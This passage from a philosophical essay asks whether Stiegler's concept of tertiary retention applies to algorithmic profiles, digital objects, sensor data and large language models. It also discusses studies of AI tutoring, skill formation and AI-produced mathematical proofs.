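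In her reply, Rouvroy agreed with him about understanding and reason, and went further. She suggested that algorithmic governmentality makes synthetic judgements *a priori*, Kant's term for judgements that add to our knowledge without relying on experience. This cannot be right as it stands. A profile may precede a particular person's act, but it still relies on experience because it is built entirely from records of what people have done. She was more convincing when she added that birth, illness and physical suffering affect people in ways that data don't capture, and that a common life depends on being affected by the suffering of others.

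Crogan (2019), in *Bernard Stiegler on algorithmic governmentality*, presents Stiegler's disagreement with Rouvroy and Berns as one about truth. On his account, they think that algorithmic governmentality creates a new "regime of truth", Michel Foucault's phrase for the procedures by which a society settles what to accept as true. Stiegler accepts most of their analysis but rejects this claim. In the debate itself, Rouvroy and Stiegler were closer than this account suggests. Rouvroy said she had not chosen the title of her talk and saw a crisis of regimes of truth more than a new one. A witness commits herself to a statement that others can examine, but a profile can take effect without anyone testifying.

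Rouvroy and Stiegler differed more over causes and remedies. Rouvroy saw data mining as a symptom and blamed a laziness that leads people to let algorithms decide for them. Stiegler put more weight on how the tools are designed. He said he could not believe in a ban on big data, and that the task was to make automated systems that people can interrupt and interpret. He called this "de-automatising".

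Stiegler had worked on the idea for decades. He had helped to develop models of computing tools to support interpretation with the French National Library, and his Institute for Research and Innovation was building others. One of its programs, *Lignes de temps*, lays a film out along a timeline so that viewers can mark passages, add comments and compare their readings. The computer does a good deal of analysis but leaves people to argue about what the film means. Stiegler values such records because they make conflicts of interpretation public. A music service built on this principle might show the listener her log, let her say why she skipped a song, and put her in touch with people who disagreed.

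This proposal is attractive, but it does not explain why a company that profits from automatic suggestions would adopt it. Stiegler's answer was that the present system would destroy itself. He borrowed an example from Frédéric Kaplan, who had studied how Google makes money from words. If that business makes language less diverse, it will eventually have nothing left to exploit. The play log has the same weakness on a small scale, because the service narrows the listening it is supposed to learn from. But events have not supported this forecast so far, as companies that depend on behavioural data have grown enormously since 2014.

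### Digital objects and tertiary protention

Hui was close to Stiegler, his mentor, but starts from the things people handle online. He calls them digital objects, and his examples include YouTube videos and Facebook profiles. Each consists of data and metadata, which are data about data. For a streamed song, the sound file is data, while the title, performer and genre are metadata. The sound file may stay the same for years while the metadata grow, as listeners add the song to playlists and the service links it to other songs.

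A gramophone record is also related to other records, but these relations used to exist mainly in a collector's head or in a catalogue. Hui argues that in a digital system the relations themselves become material, as code and data that programs can act on. A digital object means little by itself. A Facebook invitation, for instance, makes no sense without the network of users behind it. This explains how the program could predict what the listener would do, which Stiegler's account of speed leaves out. The prediction was possible only because the service had recorded her evenings and those of 200 other people in the same form.

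Someone had to choose that form. Hui points out in a 2016 chapter that behavioural data already have a structure when a system captures them, so they are not really raw. In the example, the log records how long the listener heard a piece but not whether she was paying attention.

In 2012, Hui described digital objects as external memories that condition both how people retrieve the past and how they anticipate the future. In his book *On the Existence of Digital Objects* (2016), he calls the second of these tertiary protention. Dada considers this the book's pivotal moment in her review, *Yuk Hui, ‘On The Existence of Digital Objects’*. She reads Hui as concluding that older technical objects are objects of cultural memory, whereas digital objects are oriented towards the future and are therefore tertiary protentions rather than tertiary retentions.

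If that is Hui's view, it misplaces the distinction. The play log is a record of the past, and the service uses it to predict. Moriarty Cole (2023) says more generally that predictive technologies infer the future by analysing past data. External expectations also existed before computers. A printed railway timetable records the expectation that a train will leave at 8.05, and passengers arrange their mornings around it. The suggested piano piece is unusual because the expectation concerns one particular person, who cannot inspect it, and because the system acts on it without waiting for her.

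Stiegler had used the term "tertiary protention" himself, but Dillet (2017), in *Proletarianization, Deproletarianization, and the Rise of the Amateur*, finds that he hardly ever mentions it and that his only example is money. A banknote is worth something because people expect others to accept it later. It therefore gives trust a material form and makes it calculable as credit. Dillet is surprised that Stiegler gives no other examples, and suggests that written utopias, constitutions and religious books could also count.

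These examples differ from Hui's. A constitution supports hopes that citizens have and can discuss, whereas the music service's figure of 0.85 is an estimate about someone who may have no corresponding hope. It is doubtful whether the service "expects" anything, just as it is doubtful whether a disc retains a melody in Husserl's sense. The term "tertiary protention" therefore covers both things that support human expectations and things that substitute for them.

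A follower of Stiegler could say that Hui's new term is unnecessary, because Stiegler's formula for attention already makes expectations depend on external supports. The formula does explain how a support influences the expectations a person forms, but the listener at five past eleven had not formed one. Hui's term is useful for cases like this, as long as it does not imply that only computers can produce them.

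### Data that nobody experienced

The play log recorded music that a listener had heard. Mark Hansen's *Feed-Forward* (2015) deals with a harder case, in which systems record events that no one was ever aware of. Hansen argues that sensors and data-gathering systems increasingly operate beneath conscious perception and too quickly for it. People learn of the events these systems register only later, if at all, when the results feed forward into what they do next.

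Stiegler describes tertiary retention as a material copy of an element of memory. A wristband's record of a sleeper's pulse does not fit that definition. She did not experience her heart rate, so she could not have retained or forgotten it, and there was no memory to copy.

If Stiegler widened the definition of tertiary retention to include any trace, tree rings would count, and he would be blurring the kinds of memory, which is what he accused Derrida of doing. His idea of inheritance would not help either, because a book or a tool passes on experience that somebody lived through, and nobody lived through the pulse reading.

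The later use of the data is a more promising place to look. If the sleeper reads on her phone at breakfast that she had a restless night, she may remember the night as a bad one and expect to be tired. The data has then become part of her memory and expectations, much as a diary entry might, so it seems reasonable to call it a tertiary retention from then on.

That solution leaves out data that never come back to her. An insurer's program might use the same reading to raise her premium without telling her why. Tertiary retention is supposed to condition what a person perceives or remembers, and the reading would not do that, though it would affect her life considerably. Much of the listener's profile raises the same problem, since nobody ever experienced the fact that 170 people out of 200 let a piano piece finish. Rouvroy's account handles these cases more easily than Stiegler's, because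 she can object to how a company uses a profile without showing that it is anybody's memory.

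## Are large language models a form of tertiary retention?

Stiegler died in August 2020, more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so others have had to apply his concept to large language models. In *Too Soon / Too Late*, a memorial lecture for Stiegler, Ross (2023) offered three philosophical viewpoints on what ChatGPT means.

A language model writes by repeatedly estimating which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next and adding one. Developers build the model by collecting an enormous amount of text and using it to adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts that text well. When a user asks a question, the model uses the weights to produce an answer, and the company may save the conversation. Whether "the model" is a tertiary retention depends on whether the term refers to the training text, the weights, the answer or the saved conversation.

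### Four candidates

The training text is easy to classify as tertiary retention. It consists largely of exact copies of books, articles and forum posts that people wrote. These were tertiary retentions before any developer collected them, and they remain so when copied.

The weights are harder to classify, because they keep patterns from the training text without keeping most of the text itself. Suppose the whole training text is "Anna drinks tea" and "Ben drinks coffee", and a toy program counts only which words start sentences and which word follows which. Its table shows that half the sentences start with "Anna" and half with "Ben", that "drinks" follows either name, and that "tea" and "coffee" each follow "drinks" half the time. The table would be identical if Anna had drunk the coffee and Ben the tea, so nobody could work out from it who drank what. The program can also write "Anna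 drinks coffee", with a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, although no one wrote that sentence or saw Anna drink coffee.

Real models take far more of the preceding text into account, so they keep much more of what they were trained on, including some exact passages. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, for example, got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce parts of its training text word for word. But nobody can recover the whole text from the weights.

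This loss does not disqualify them, because Stiegler required exactness only of orthothetic records, not of every tertiary retention. A flint tool, for example, preserves its maker's gesture very loosely. His description of tertiary retention as a copy of an element of memory is more of a problem, since the weights blend the writing of millions of people and belong to none of them. His idea of collective secondary retentions, such as phrases in common use, helps here. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2026) reaches a similar view in *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, without citing Stiegler. He argues that generative AI retrieves and combines information using formulas, that much of human culture is formulaic too, and that formulas are traditions. He concludes that generative AI is "mechanized/prosthetic tradition". A tradition held in an apparatus outside the body is very nearly what Stiegler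 meant by tertiary retention.

Chatonsky and Citton, in *La quatrième mémoire*, think that statistical models need a new category, "quaternary retention". They argue that a disc replays the same performance each time, whereas a model generates things that resemble what it was trained on. The difference is real, but it is not clear that it calls for a fourth kind of memory. Shalizi cites Albert Lord's *The Singer of Tales*, a study of oral poets who rebuilt long epics from stock phrases at each performance. Memory that produces a likeness rather than an exact copy is therefore not new. It is new for an object to do this, but "tertiary" already covers objects that hold memory.

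Chatonsky and Citton's best example is a generated song rather than a model's weights. In August 2023, a producer in Nancy used voice-cloning software to make the Belgian singer Angèle "sing" a song she had never performed, and several million people listened. Unlike people who play a Sarah Bernhardt record, these listeners could not be sure that the performer had ever voiced the words.

A generated answer has the same problem. If a student asks a chatbot for a mill worker's account of a day in 1850, she may get a vivid first-person paragraph that draws on real testimony, but no mill worker lived the day it describes. A novelist's mill worker is invented too, though the novel at least records what the novelist imagined. The chatbot's paragraph becomes a tertiary retention only in a weaker sense, because once the student has read it, the saved file lets her return to her own past reading.

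The saved conversation fits the definition better, because it is an exact record of an exchange she took part in. It is reliable evidence of what the chatbot told her, but not of whether that was true. If the service adds the old conversation to the model's input next time, the conversation will also influence the new answer, even if she doesn't reread it.

### Copying how a scholar reasons

Deng and Liu (2026), in *The Relic Condition*, claim to have made "a new species of tertiary retention", which preserves how a scholar thinks rather than what the scholar said. They worked from the publications of two leading figures in critical heritage studies, without asking either for consent. They processed 8 books, 8 chapters and 52 papers for Scholar A, about 1,742 pages in all, and 35 items for Scholar B.

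They looked for recurring features, such as how the scholar defines a topic, what counts as good evidence and which arguments to refuse. They kept a feature only if it appeared in at least two texts or three separate arguments. They then turned the features into nine modules of instructions for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, whose weights they left unchanged.

The resulting "scholar-bots" commented on a doctoral proposal, reviewed a manuscript, wrote lectures and debated each other. Three senior academics assessed the work:

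- Every report on reviewing and supervision judged that the bots had met the required standard.
- The one assessor who scored Scholar B's bot in full gave it averages of 4.6 out of 5 for reviewing, 4.4 for supervision and 4.2 for lecturing. Its lowest mark was a 3 for handling questions.
- Six overall assessments all placed the bots at or above Senior Lecturer, an Australian rank roughly equal to a tenured associate professor in the United States.

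Ten research students also gave the bots an average rating of 6.68 out of 7, but all ten personally knew the author who ran the study.

This shows that GPT-5.4 did good academic work with the instructions, but not how much the instructions contributed. Deng and Liu report that ordinary chatbots fell short on the same kinds of task, but this was their own judgement, and they did not publish the full comparison. There is better evidence that the instructions captured something of each scholar. Assessors independently described Scholar A's bot as stronger at policing concepts and Scholar B's as stronger at turning concepts into research designs. Each bot also kept its main commitments when the researchers reversed the speaking order.

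"How the scholar thinks" is still too strong, since the method recovers how someone argues in print. Objects could already preserve procedures, as Stiegler's machine tool preserved gestures. Deng and Liu extend this to academic judgement, which is a large step. But their instructions are ordinary text that a person could read and follow, so they are a familiar kind of tertiary retention. What is new is that a model can follow them without the involvement of a person who understands heritage studies.

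### Choosing what goes on record

*The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (Hua, 2026) examines records that people still sign. When a doctor uses an AI scribe, software listens to the conversation with the patient and drafts a note for the doctor to check. Hua reports 44.6 per cent adoption of such tools across 1.2 million outpatient encounters at the University of California, San Francisco health system. Hua argues that, just as a person's memories filter what she takes in, software now filters what an organisation will remember before any human has approved it.

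Suppose a patient mentions headaches, a new pill and, in passing, her husband's death, and the draft note leaves out the death. The doctor would probably notice a wrong dose, because it is on the page, but she could much more easily overlook a missing remark. A note the doctor wrote herself was also evidence of what she thought mattered, whereas a signed draft may show only that she saw nothing to object to.

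Hua argues for this effect but does not test it. Doctors also leave things out of notes they write themselves, and printed forms determined which questions doctors asked long before AI. Hua acknowledges a similar point about filing cabinets and databases. A useful experiment would compare what doctors omit from their own notes with which of the software's omissions they leave uncorrected. If the clinic kept the audio, researchers could check both kinds of notes against it.

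### Erkan's objection

Ekin Erkan's *A Promethean Philosophy of External Technologies, Empiricism, & the Concept* (2020) places Stiegler in a tradition that treats technology as human capacities moved outside the body. The nineteenth-century philosopher Ernst Kapp, for example, described tools as projections of bodily organs. Erkan doubts that any theory of this kind can explain modern AI, arguing that it tells us little about deep learning, in which a many-layered network adjusts its own weights to reduce its errors.

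Erkan's main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google DeepMind that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It started with the rules but no records of human games, so it is hard to say whose memory it holds. Erkan prefers the approach of the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who understood machines through their exchanges with their surroundings. On this view, a network is less like an external memory than like a bacterium that finds food by responding to differences in sugar concentration.

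Erkan also credits AlphaGo Zero with beating the champions Lee Sedol and Ke Jie and with playing "move 37", but earlier versions of AlphaGo played those games. The version that beat Lee and played move 37 had first trained on records of human play, so it began with tertiary retentions, as language models do. But developers now train language models further on problems whose answers a computer can check, and this stage is more like AlphaGo Zero's training.

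This objection does not necessarily defeat Stiegler's concept, which describes an object's role in human memory, not how the object works. A book is a tertiary retention whether or not anyone can explain printing. The objection is more damaging when Stiegler uses an object's role to infer what it will never be able to do.

### Can people delegate interpretation?

In *The Age of Disruption*, Stiegler argued that "interpretation cannot be delegated to an analytical system of tertiary retentions" (quoted in Mollema 2024, *Social AI and The Equation of Wittgenstein's Language User With Calvino's Literature Machine*). He held that records open up possibilities but can't choose between them, because choosing means breaking with what happens automatically.

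Mollema applies this to language models using a 1967 lecture by the novelist Italo Calvino, who imagined a machine that would try out combinations of words until one had an unexpected effect on a reader. Mollema thinks language models are machines of this sort. They automate writing, but a reader still has to find meaning in the text they produce.

Stiegler's claim is partly true by definition. A writer can ask a model for ten endings to a story, then ask it to pick the best and give reasons. If choosing means breaking with automatism, the model has not chosen, however good its pick, because it is an automatic system. But under that definition, the claim does not limit what the model can accomplish.

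Mathematics is a better test, because mathematicians can check whether a choice was right. *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* (December 2026), in "Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?", reports that on 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settled the problem. When a globe turns, every point on its axis stays on the axis, so the axis is an invariant subspace of the rotation. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether something similar holds in infinitely many dimensions, specifically whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero point alone or the whole space. Claude's paper proves that the answer is no by constructing an operator that has no such subspace. An internal model found the argument, Anthropic's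 researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

If Stiegler meant that automated systems cannot make discoveries, this refutes him. Mathematicians had the same literature and had not found the construction. If the proof was already present in the training text, then a human proof is equally present in the papers its author had read. This was not an isolated case. "Quantifying the mathocalypse" (djbinder, December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results.

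If he meant deciding what is worth pursuing, his claim has not been refuted. People posed the invariant subspace problem and decided that it mattered. djbinder ranked problems by how often papers mention them, so that list also reflects earlier human interest. But these results do not rule out a program that could choose good problems. Stiegler's distinction between understanding and reason may explain why people should not delegate such decisions, but it does not show that they cannot, since a funding agency could already let a program choose its projects.

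"Cannot" is right in one sense. A mathematician who wants to understand why the counterexample works has to go through the argument herself, because nobody and nothing can understand it for her.

Yuk Hui sets a related limit in *Kant Machine* (2026), though he starts from Kant. According to Roome's *Book Review*, Hui asks what makes a machine intelligent, whether one can be moral, and whether an algorithm could bring perpetual peace. He holds that moral action requires freedom and a kind of judgement that resists full calculation. Roome connects the book with Stiegler's interest in the technical organs of memory, but mentions no discussion of whether a language model is a tertiary retention.

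Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Philosopher of technology Yuk Hui* (2026) reports that Hui rejects the assumption that larger datasets automatically produce more knowledgeable machines, and refers to Jorge Luis Borges's story "Funes the Memorious". Funes remembers every leaf he has seen but can hardly form a general idea. He illustrates a training archive well, but not a model's weights, which lose most of the detail and keep the patterns.

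### Do people lose skills?

Stiegler's followers expect language models to cause proletarianization. According to Labourdette's *Notes for a philosophy at the age of artificial intelligences*, the philosopher Anne Alombert holds that these models proletarianize people's expression and weaken their cognitive capacities. *Automation and Loss of Knowledge*, an essay in *Electronic Book Review*, adds that people lose knowledge unless they use the time they save to learn something else.

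Such losses are hard to see in people's work. Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou point out in *The Intercepted Self* (2025) that a fluent text no longer shows that the person who prompted it knows the subject. Researchers therefore have to test what people still know and can do without the AI. Erkan complains that Stiegler never measured the losses he described, but several recent studies have tried to.

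Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, reported in *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025). Some students practised mathematics with their notes and textbooks, some with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and some with a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers. During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised scores by 48 per cent and the hint version by 127 per cent. In an exam without AI, the students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent worse than the textbook group, while those who had used the hint version scored about the same as the textbook group.

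*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found something similar among 52 mostly junior programmers learning an unfamiliar software library. Those who had an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a later quiz, against 67 per cent for those without one, and were not significantly faster. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who let it write the code.

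Both studies show people failing to gain a skill, not losing one they had. This fits Hua's worry that junior lawyers who never draft contracts will be unable to check the ones AI drafts. It is less clear that experienced lawyers would forget what they know.

A widely reported study by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people while they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or unaided. The ChatGPT users showed weaker brain connectivity than the other groups, and in the first session 15 of the 18 could not quote correctly from the essay they had just produced. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, caution that the study was small and short, and that neuroscientists dispute whether weaker connectivity means impairment. The failure to quote has a simple explanation, since people remember sentences better when they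 have composed them.

Other results count against a general loss. Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning*, taught 194 Harvard physics students one lesson in class and another with a specially designed AI tutor. The students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant. Agents resolved about 15 per cent more problems per hour, and novices gained the most. When the assistant went down, agents who had been using it still worked faster than before they got it. The rollout was not randomised, so this evidence is weaker than an experiment's, but it suggests that novices had learned something. The assistant based its suggested replies on records of earlier agents'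 conversations, so in Stiegler's terms a tertiary retention was passing on skilled workers' knowledge.

Stiegler was also concerned with what a whole society knows, which short studies of individuals cannot measure. Kallel and El Louadi discuss a 2026 model by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues in which people add to public knowledge as a by-product of solving their own problems. In Kallel and El Louadi's simplified version, next year's stock of knowledge is

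G′ = (1 − δ)G + λe

where G is this year's stock, δ the share that decays, e people's average effort and λ the amount that effort adds. If δ and λ are both 0.1 and effort is 0.8, the stock stays at 0.8, because 0.08 is lost and 0.08 gained each year. If AI leads people to halve their effort, the stock drops only to 0.76 in the first year, which few would notice, but it goes on falling towards 0.4.

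Nobody has measured how much people actually cut their effort, and the stock of public knowledge need not fall if they spend the time they save on other work that adds to it. Kallel and El Louadi cite suggestive evidence from Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer one another's questions. The number of questions there fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable platforms, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Programmers may simply have started asking chatbots instead. Some of those conversations still exist as exact records, but other programmers with the same problem can't search them.
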